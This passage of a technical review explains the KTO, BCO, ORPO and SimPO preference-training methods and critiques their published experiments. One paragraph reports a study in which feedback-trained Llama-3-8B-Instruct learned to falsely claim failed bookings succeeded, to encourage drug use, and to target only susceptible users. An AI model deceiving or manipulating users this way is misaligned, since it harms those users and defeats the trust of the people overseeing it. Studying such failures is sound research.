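where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the label. The sign is minus for desirable responses, whose probability therefore rises, and plus for undesirable ones. The table compares the factor $\sigma(\beta u)(1-\sigma(\beta u))$ with the weight in DPO's gradient, both at $\beta = 0.1$. For KTO, "wrong by 40 nats" means that a desirable response is 40 below the reference point or an undesirable one 40 above it. For DPO, it means that the log-ratio of the dispreferred response is 40 higher than that of the preferred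 one. (A nat is one unit of natural log-probability.)

| Position of the example | KTO factor | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by 40 nats | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Wrong by 20 nats | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| At zero | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Right by 20 nats | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| Right by 40 nats | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO gives the most weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives them almost none. KTO's weighting helps when labels are wrong. As in DPO, every example starts with an implicit reward of zero. If a user has clicked thumbs-down on a good answer by mistake, training on similar, correctly labelled answers raises its probability, and the mistaken label loses influence. Small changes per token can add up to a large shift for the whole response. If the log-probability of a 100-token response shifts by 40 nats, each token's probability has changed by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

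The same thing happens to correct labels on difficult examples. If the rest of the data pushes the policy away from an unusual but good answer, KTO stops learning from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta = 0.01$, an example that is wrong by 40 nats still has a factor of 0.24.

KTO also differs from DPO when people disagree about which response is better. If 55% of people prefer one of two responses, DPO stops at a margin of 0.20. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with equal starting probabilities, this gives the majority's choice a probability of 88%. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, each KTO update raises the odds of the majority's choice, however strongly the reference model favours the other. They present this as an advantage, but it means that training has no stopping point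 short of 100%, even when the majority is narrow. They concede that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses (HALOs). A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

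Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive factor, $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point, $v_{x,y}$ is any function that never decreases, $a_{x,y}$ is a nonzero coefficient, and $C$ depends only on the data. They prove that DPO and the clipped PPO loss both qualify.

To test whether being a human-aware loss matters, the KTO paper compared two such losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two other methods on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The other methods were conditional SFT, which trains on responses marked as good or bad, and SLiC, which combines a margin loss on pairs with ordinary language modelling. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the differences were significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four methods are too few to show that the shared form was the reason. The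 definition of a human-aware loss is also very broad, since it requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity.

More surprisingly, offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, even though its only reward was +1 for preferred responses and −1 for dispreferred ones. This suggested that a binary signal might be enough and led to KTO.

### The original experiments

The 2024 experiments mostly used preference datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so $n$ pairs became $2n$ examples. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO on the same seven models, as judged by GPT-4. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, but the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

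They also trained an SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preferences. The table includes their ablations, each of which changes one part of KTO. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BigBench-Hard tests varied kinds of reasoning, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates.

| Training | GSM8K | BigBench-Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
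|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, $\log\sigma$ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, no diminishing sensitivity | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

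KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but made the model 5 points worse on TydiQA. The value function matters most. With $\log\sigma$, which keeps a high weight on badly wrong examples as DPO does, most of KTO's advantage disappears. Without diminishing sensitivity, no example is down-weighted, and the BigBench-Hard score collapses. The evidence that the reference point matters is weaker, because all the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, and a 4-point difference would then be within the noise.

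Halving the data to one response per prompt lowered KTO's scores only slightly on most benchmarks. In a similar test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, this restriction removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own 63% of the time, against 65% for KTO with all the data and 60% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals are about 4 points either way, so KTO's lead over DPO is not clear. Human judges saw a larger gap between KTO with all the data and DPO, 73% to 62%, over 214 comparisons for each.

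KTO also worked with very unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B but kept all the undesirable ones, which left about 55% of the dataset. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate and still got better results than DPO with all the data.

On Llama-13B and Llama-30B, KTO without SFT did about as well as KTO after SFT. DPO without SFT made responses far longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly unchanged.

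Most of these comparisons used DPO's default learning rate for every method, but Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate 2 to 10 times higher for KTO. At 8 billion parameters, their default is $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO. The comparisons may therefore understate KTO's performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend starting with $\beta = 0.1$, going lower if the model has already trained on the same data and up to 0.5 if it is already well aligned.

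*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* gives two theoretical reasons why KTO could beat DPO even on paired preferences, the data DPO is designed for. The first is that KTO resists noisy and contradictory labels, which fits the ablation with $\log\sigma$. The second is that two reward functions can predict the same preferences but give people different amounts of value. This second reason is weak because its proof adds a constant to every reward while holding the reference point fixed. If the reference point were the average reward, as in the definition of a human-aware loss, it would move by the same constant and the values would not change.

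### Does the theory apply to text?

KTO assumes that a value function for money also describes how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this is almost certainly wrong, and propose finding better value functions as future work. A gambler knows how much money is at stake, but a reader doesn't know how training has changed a response's probability, which is what the log-ratio measures. In the ablations, a loss that flattens out in both directions worked well on these benchmarks. This doesn't establish that it worked because it resembles human judgement, since resistance to bad labels would explain the same results.

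*Humanline* extends the analogy by adding the weighting function that KTO left out. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes, and acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. Their version of KTO limits each token's probability ratio and regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this closed the performance gap between KTO on fixed data and KTO on fresh samples. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which does not depend on the weighting function.

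The other doubtful assumption, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive, is that every preferred response is good. The response that gave 11 as the answer to 7 plus 2 would count as desirable because it was preferred. If both responses in a pair are excellent, KTO trains the policy away from the slightly worse one, whereas DPO has to learn only the difference between them. Thumbs-up data avoids the need to convert pairs into labels, but it still records nothing between good and bad. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, identify this as a weakness for long texts and report better results from a version of KTO that calibrates its training signal within groups of responses.

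### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up labels will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down labels on coding prompts. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, designed a method for this problem, called BCO. It trains the policy as a classifier that has to tell desirable from undesirable responses by their implicit rewards. If $a$ is the implicit reward of a desirable response and $b$ that of an undesirable one, they show that

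$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a-\delta) - \log\sigma(\delta-b)$$

for any number $\delta$. The left side is DPO's loss, and the right side needs no pairs because each term involves only one response. With $a = 6$, $b = 4$ and $\delta = 0$, the left side is 0.13 and the right side 4.02. Setting $\delta$ to 5, halfway between the rewards, reduces the right side to 0.63. BCO uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the two groups, so $\delta$ plays the same part as KTO's reference point. A small classifier also estimates how likely each prompt is to come from the thumbs-up data, and BCO gives more weight to undesirable responses whose prompts resemble those.

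In one test, Jung and colleagues took most of the desirable examples from one task and most of the undesirable examples from another, and only a quarter of the data came from prompts that had both. On the second task, KTO made the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM worse than the SFT model, while BCO made it better. BCO without the prompt weights also did worse than the SFT model on that task, so the mismatch in prompts probably caused KTO's decline.

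BCO's results are hard to reconcile with the KTO ablations. Its classification loss without the prompt weights is nearly the same as KTO with $\log\sigma$, which did badly in the table above, yet Jung and colleagues found that this loss beat DPO in two of four tests on paired data. They also found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They trained every method at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the KTO default, which may explain part of the difference. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favours BCO over KTO because BCO's gradients remain informative across examples. But BCO also gives up KTO's protection against bad labels, since at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives a weight of 0.98 to an example that is wrong by 40 nats.

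### Uses since 2024

Recent work has applied KTO where single labels are easier to get than pairs. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on 4,830 good and 2,143 bad examples. In the good examples, the model answered a factual question correctly only when it reasoned first; in the bad ones, only when it didn't. Plain KTO did slightly better than SFT on Qwen3-8B but worse on a smaller DeepSeek model. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models on the results of running their code, and *ToolRec* (2026) applies it to query suggestions in on-device assistants. For speech synthesis, *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) gives each token its own weight, because a single label for a whole utterance doesn't show which part was wrong.

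Training on real users' clicks risks teaching a model to deceive or manipulate them, a risk that these applications mostly avoid. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran KTO repeatedly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each time using thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels that simulated users gave the latest version. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use by users who wanted approval. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, it learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and behaved normally with the rest. Williams and colleagues blame the feedback, not KTO, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results.

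## ORPO: one training stage and no reference model

Unlike KTO, ORPO needs preference pairs, but it can train a pretrained model in a single stage with no reference model. *ORPO*, by Hong, Lee and Thorne, presents the method as a correction for an unwanted side effect of SFT on preference data.

### What SFT does to dispreferred responses

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses rose together. Although the model never trained on the dispreferred responses, they sometimes became more probable than the preferred ones.

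Their explanation is that the SFT loss contains only the probability of the correct next token, so nothing penalises the alternatives. This is incomplete, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the correct one lowers the others at that point in the text. But a dispreferred response soon departs from the preferred one, and after that its tokens follow text that SFT never trains on. Both responses answer the same prompt, often in a similar style, so a model that learns to write one also becomes more likely to write the other.

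The remedy draws on unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving unwanted tokens a high probability. To prevent repetition, for example, unlikelihood training penalises tokens that the model has just used. ORPO instead penalises the dispreferred response to each prompt, so it doesn't need a list of unwanted tokens. Its penalty also weakens as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, which reduces the risk of the degenerate text that Rafailov and colleagues got from unlikelihood training.

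### The loss

ORPO uses the average probability per token, calculated as a geometric mean. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}, \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be these averages for the preferred and dispreferred responses, and OR the ratio of their odds. For each pair, the loss adds a preference term, with weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response:

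$$\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda\log\sigma(\log\mathrm{OR}), \qquad \mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}$$

Suppose the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the dispreferred one. Their odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405. The preference term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is $-\log\sigma(0.405) = 0.511$. The SFT term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss is 0.744. Replacing the log odds ratio with the log-ratio of the two probabilities, 0.223, would give a preference term of 0.588.

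ORPO computes the odds from a probability averaged over tokens, so a 100-token response with odds of 1 has an actual probability of $0.5^{100}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$. The formula is often written with a plain $P(y\mid x)$, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and this is easy to mistake for the probability of the whole response. Without the averaging, $1-P$ would be almost exactly 1, and the odds ratio would be practically the same as the plain ratio of probabilities.

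Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because they expected a plain probability ratio to suppress dispreferred responses too strongly. If the preferred response's probability stays at 0.5, the dispreferred response's probability must fall to 0.12 for a log odds ratio of 2, but to 0.07 for a log probability ratio of 2. They worried that such strong suppression would make a model that hasn't yet adapted to the task produce degenerate text.

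In a test on the UltraFeedback dataset, the plain ratio quickly drove the average log-probability of dispreferred tokens below −4, a probability of under 2% per token. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The test did not measure the quality of the resulting text. Multiplying the plain log-ratio by a constant above 1 would also reduce the gap that training requires, but the ORPO paper doesn't report trying this.

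### What one training step does

The gradient of the preference term is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log p_w}{1-p_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The published derivation omits the first minus sign. This is harmless in practice because software computes the gradient from the loss.

The fraction in front is a weight between 0 and 1, like the one in DPO's gradient, but it depends on how the model itself ranks the pair. A badly misranked pair therefore starts with a weight close to 1 rather than 0.5, as in DPO.

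The factors $1/(1-p)$ appear because the loss uses odds rather than probabilities. They grow with a response's probability, from 1.1 when $p = 0.1$ to 2 when $p = 0.5$ and 10 when $p = 0.9$. *ORPO* describes the opposite, with the factors amplifying the gradient when the probability is low. The paper's next sentence, that the model adapts to preferred responses faster as their probability increases, is closer to the formula.

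The table combines the two parts of the loss at $\lambda = 0.1$. The third column is the weight, the fourth is the total coefficient raising $\log p_w$ (including 1 from the SFT term), and the last is the coefficient lowering $\log p_l$.

| $p_w$ | $p_l$ | Weight | Upward push on the preferred response | Downward push on the dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
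| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

At this setting, ORPO is mostly SFT. The downward push is strongest when the model gives a rejected response a high probability, and it almost disappears once that response is unlikely. With $\lambda = 1$, the values in the first row would be 1.80 and 0.67.

### What ORPO assumes

Unlike DPO's loss, ORPO's is not derived from an objective with a reward and a KL penalty, and its optimum can differ greatly from DPO's. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, each is one token long, and 60% of people prefer A. The SFT term is lowest when the policy answers A 60% of the time, since A is the preferred response in 60% of the data. The preference term is lowest at 55%. ORPO's optimum lies between these figures whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the policy roughly reproduces the split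 in opinion. The best policy for RLHF and DPO answers A 98% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model favours neither response.

ORPO has no reference model, so it depends on the SFT term to keep the policy close to sensible text. This term is only loosely comparable to the KL penalty in other methods, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the two as playing the same role. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model on anything it writes, whereas the SFT term discourages it from making the dataset's preferred responses unlikely. The SFT term therefore doesn't protect abilities that the starting model had but the dataset doesn't exercise. This matters little for a pretrained model that can't yet hold a conversation, but more for one that is already a good assistant.

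The SFT term does not always stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of $\lambda$. At 0.1, preferred responses became more likely, and the likelihood of dispreferred responses stayed close behind and did not fall. At 0.5, preferred responses became more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, as intended. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. In an earlier run at 1.0 with OPT-350M, only the dispreferred responses became less likely, so the safe range for $\lambda$ seems to depend on the model and the data.

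On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B trained with $\lambda = 1$ did worse than with $\lambda = 0.1$ on extraction, maths and reasoning, but better on roleplay and the humanities. *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which uses ORPO to teach a smaller model to favour good reasoning traces over bad ones, sets $\lambda$ to 1 and cites the original paper for the choice. The MT-Bench results are a reason for caution about that setting, although they come from general chat data rather than reasoning traces.

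ORPO also assumes that preferred responses are worth imitating. For the pair whose preferred response gave 7 plus 2 as 11, the SFT term would train the model to write that answer. The assumption is reasonable when people or strong models wrote the preferred responses, but doubtful when a preferred response is only the better of two poor attempts.

### The link to length-normalised rewards

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, show that ORPO's preference term is closely related to a version of DPO without a reference model:

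$$-\log\sigma(\log\mathrm{OR}) \;\le\; -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\log p_w - \log p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The right side uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, as SimPO does, and multiplies the difference in rewards by $1/(1-p_l)$ where DPO would use $\beta$. In the example with 0.5 and 0.4, this multiplier is 1.67 and the right side is 0.524, close to the true value of 0.511.

Zhao and colleagues prove the inequality for pairs where the preferred response already has the higher average probability, but it holds for every pair. The log-odds are a convex function of $\log p$, and the expression inside the right-hand logistic function comes from the tangent to that curve at $\log p_l$. The tangent never rises above the curve. The approximation is good only when the two probabilities are close. If $p_w$ is 0.1 and $p_l$ is 0.5, the log odds ratio is −2.2, but the approximation gives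 −3.2.

In practice, ORPO has a $\beta$ that nobody sets. It rises with the average token probability of the dispreferred response, from 1.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 10 at 0.9.

### The original experiments

The main experiments in 2024 fine-tuned pretrained models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback alone. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates without length control.

| Base model | Training | Win rate | Standard error |
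|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 0.11% | 0.06 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 0.78% | 0.22 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 6.35% | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | Meta's RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 4.96% | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 9.44% | 0.85 |
| Mistral (7B) | SFT, then DPO (Zephyr-beta) | 10.99% | 0.96 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO (Mistral-ORPO-alpha) | 11.33% | 0.97 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO, cleaned data (Mistral-ORPO-beta) | 12.20% | 0.98 |

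The comparison with Zephyr-beta is the most useful because another team had built that model and tuned it well. Mistral-ORPO-beta led by 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. It was also trained on a cleaned version of the data. The version trained without the cleaning led by only 0.3 points, and it lost to Zephyr-beta by 87.9% to 90.6% on the older AlpacaEval benchmark. The evidence therefore shows that one stage of training on one dataset could roughly match a pipeline that first needed SFT on a separate set of conversations, but not that ORPO produces a better model than DPO.

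The Phi-2 result has a weak baseline, though it looks far more impressive. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred responses, the model had almost no wins, and DPO started from that model. The DPO runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO on 8-billion-parameter models, and in most cases the evaluation loss was rising again by the third epoch. Hong and colleagues left $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout. For every model except Mistral, they trained ORPO for up to 10 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss.

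The same two-stage recipe failed completely on Llama-2, where neither the SFT model nor the DPO model produced outputs that could be evaluated. The ORPO paper takes this as support for its method, which learned the task from the same limited data. But the SFT model had already failed before DPO began. These baselines show that ORPO works in a setting where one particular two-stage recipe does not, but they can't show how it compares with a properly tuned DPO run.

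To compare ORPO with PPO, the team trained smaller OPT models and used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that ORPO won.

| Model | Dataset | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Helpful and Harmless | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| OPT-350M | Helpful and Harmless | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful and Harmless | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
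| OPT-125M | UltraFeedback | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| OPT-350M | UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | UltraFeedback | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO had a clear advantage over DPO only at the largest model size. Its wins over PPO are weak evidence about RLHF in general. With OPT-350M on UltraFeedback, ORPO beat the PPO model more often than it beat the SFT model, which suggests that PPO had made the SFT model worse. PPO also optimised a 350-million-parameter reward model, smaller than the one used to compare outputs, and Hong and colleagues suspect that instability and the mismatch between the two reward models hurt PPO's results.

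They also measured diversity by sampling five responses to each of 160 prompts and comparing them using Gemini-Pro text embeddings. Responses to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after SFT and DPO, with an average similarity of 0.89 against 0.80 on Phi-2. Responses to different prompts were less alike, at 0.52 against 0.60, which they interpret as a sign that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction. The differences were in the same direction on Llama-2. However, both DPO models performed poorly, and weak models can produce varied text because much of it is wrong or off topic.

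ORPO needs half as many forward passes during training as DPO, unless DPO's reference probabilities are computed in advance. It also needs no separate SFT run.

### Later evidence on the SFT term

SLiC and CPO also combine a preference loss with an SFT term, so the value of that term matters beyond ORPO. Zhao and colleagues tested ORPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's full training. They built the preference pairs as Meng and colleagues had, from the best and worst of five responses by the model itself. After one epoch of ORPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.91%, compared with 22.92% before. DPO reached 37.95% on the same pairs. One likely reason ORPO didn't improve the win rate is that the preferred responses were the model's own, so imitating them taught it little.

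They also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 to a length-normalised version of DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama-3-70B, so it is uncertain how much the term hurts performance.

A task where the model has to reproduce specific text gave the opposite result. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) used preference training to carry corrected facts from one language to another, and compared four methods on edits from English to Chinese. ORPO did best overall, particularly at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, while DPO made the model worse than SFT alone. The paper attributes DPO's decline to its lack of an SFT term. That explanation is incomplete, because KTO also lacks an SFT term but improved the model about as much as CPO did.

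## SimPO: average log-probability as the reward

ORPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities in one part of its loss, alongside an SFT term. SimPO uses the logarithm of that mean, which is the average log-probability per token, as its whole reward and has no SFT term or reference model. Meng and colleagues proposed it in 2024 because they thought DPO trained the wrong quantity.

### The mismatch in DPO

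DPO raises the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, but the trained policy generates text without the reference model. A response can become much more likely than it was under the reference model and still be unlikely. Meng and colleagues checked about 60,500 UltraFeedback training pairs after DPO. The implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in 73% of them, but the average log-probability per token was higher in only 51%. This is close to the 53–54% that Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured on public DPO models.

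This may not be a fault, because DPO's optimum keeps part of the reference model's ranking by design. Meng and colleagues' claim that generation approximately follows the average log-probability is only loosely true. Some versions of beam search rank candidates by this average, but ordinary sampling produces each response with its full probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Meng and colleagues used sampling in their AlpacaEval 2 tests. The average is better understood as a practical way to compare responses of different lengths.

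### The loss

SimPO's implicit reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For each pair, the loss takes the difference between the two rewards and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.2, and the dispreferred one has 50 tokens with an average of −1.5. The preferred response has the higher average but the lower total, −120 compared with −75. Under a loss based on totals, this pair would be badly misranked, and training would have to make the longer response much more probable to compensate for its length.

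With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the SimPO rewards are −2.4 and −3.0. The preferred response leads by 0.3 nats per token, but the expression inside the logistic function is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. That expression reaches zero only when the lead is $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$ nats per token, which means the preferred response's tokens are on average 1.65 times as probable as the other's.

| Lead per token (nats) | Ratio of average token probabilities | Expression inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
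|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.74 | −1.6 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | −0.4 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Unlike IPO's loss, SimPO's keeps falling beyond the target, so the target only determines how quickly the pressure fades.

The gradient has the same form as DPO's, with two changes. As in ORPO, the weight depends on how the policy itself ranks the pair. SimPO also divides each response's gradient by its length, which stops long responses from dominating the update.

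SimPO's $\beta$ is much larger than DPO's because SimPO divides the log-probability by the response length. For a 200-token response, $\beta = 2$ multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, which is at the low end of the values people use for DPO's $\beta$.

### One margin for every pair

Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a home advantage, after the extension of Bradley-Terry that gives the home team a head start in sports. In SimPO, the head start always goes to the response that lost. The formula is the Rao-Kupper model described earlier, with $\gamma$ as its threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, that model predicts that two equally likely responses would tie 46% of the time.

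Because preference datasets rarely include ties, fitting with SimPO's margin spreads the rewards further apart. If 60% of people prefer one response, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the reward gap at 0.41, while SimPO with $\gamma = 1$ puts it at 0.73. For a 90% preference, the gap grows from 2.2 to 3.1. The margin therefore exaggerates weak preferences proportionally more than strong ones.

DPO's loss also contains a margin, but it varies from pair to pair, whereas SimPO uses one constant for all pairs. DPO applies the logistic function to the policy's log-odds for the pair minus the reference model's log-odds, both multiplied by $\beta$, so the reference term acts as the margin. The more strongly the reference model favours the preferred response, the more strongly the policy must favour it to reach the same loss.

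Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that this loses little, because the reference model's log-odds stayed within a fairly narrow range while they trained Pythia 1B with DPO. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. The measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 47 nats across pairs.

Zhao and colleagues treat the constant as a hidden reference model that ranks every pair correctly by the same amount per token. They then mix it with the real one:

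$$\beta\log\frac{p_w}{p_l} - \alpha\beta\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref},w}}{p_{\mathrm{ref},l}} - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO, and the subscript "ref" marks the reference model's values. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha = 1$ gives DPO with length normalisation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mixture reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.5%, compared with 44.3% for length-normalised DPO. But SimPO, after further tuning, reached 48.4% with the same number of epochs, so it is uncertain whether bringing back the reference model helps.

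No single margin suits every dataset, even if one suits every pair within a dataset. The table gives the settings that Meng and colleagues chose. In the Base set-ups, they ran SFT themselves and used existing preference pairs. In the Instruct set-ups, they started from a released chat model and had it write the responses.

| Set-up | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Target lead per token, $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
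|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct, pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | $1\times10^{-6}$ |

The target lead varies almost sevenfold, and Meng and colleagues list the need to tune $\gamma$ by hand as a limitation.

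### Fluent but wrong answers

SimPO assumes that a good response has probable tokens. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" in ten tokens, ending with the name of the city. The first nine tokens each have a log-probability of −0.1, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 70% and Canberra 20%. The average log-probability is −0.13 for the Sydney answer and −0.25 for the Canberra answer, so SimPO's reward is initially higher for the wrong answer.

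If the dataset contains this pair with Canberra as the preferred answer, SimPO handles it well. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the pair gets a weight of 0.78, while DPO would start it at 0.5. SimPO has more trouble with questions the dataset doesn't cover. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response, but SimPO's is initially high for any wrong answer to which the starting model assigns a high average log-probability, and only the training pairs can correct this.

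A similar problem arises when a long answer depends on a single token. Suppose two 100-token solutions differ only in the final number. For the right solution to lead by 0.5 nats per token, or 50 nats in total, its final number would have to be about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as the wrong one. The weight SimPO gives the pair therefore stays above 0.5 even when the model almost always gets the number right. The gradient on that token is still small, because the loss divides its log-probability by 100.

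Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how well per-token probability predicts whether an answer is correct. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers whose geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95. At $\beta = 2$, such an answer would have a SimPO reward above −0.11, close to the maximum of zero. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 of these wrong answers, and the post-trained models between 560 and 2,061. Of Mistral-7B's answers with a mean probability of at least 0.95, 96% were right before post-training and 75% after.

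Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as their base models, the post-trained models still made confident errors 4 to 14 times as often. The study shows that a post-trained model's average log-probability is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. It doesn't show that SimPO makes the problem worse, because none of the models had been trained with SimPO.

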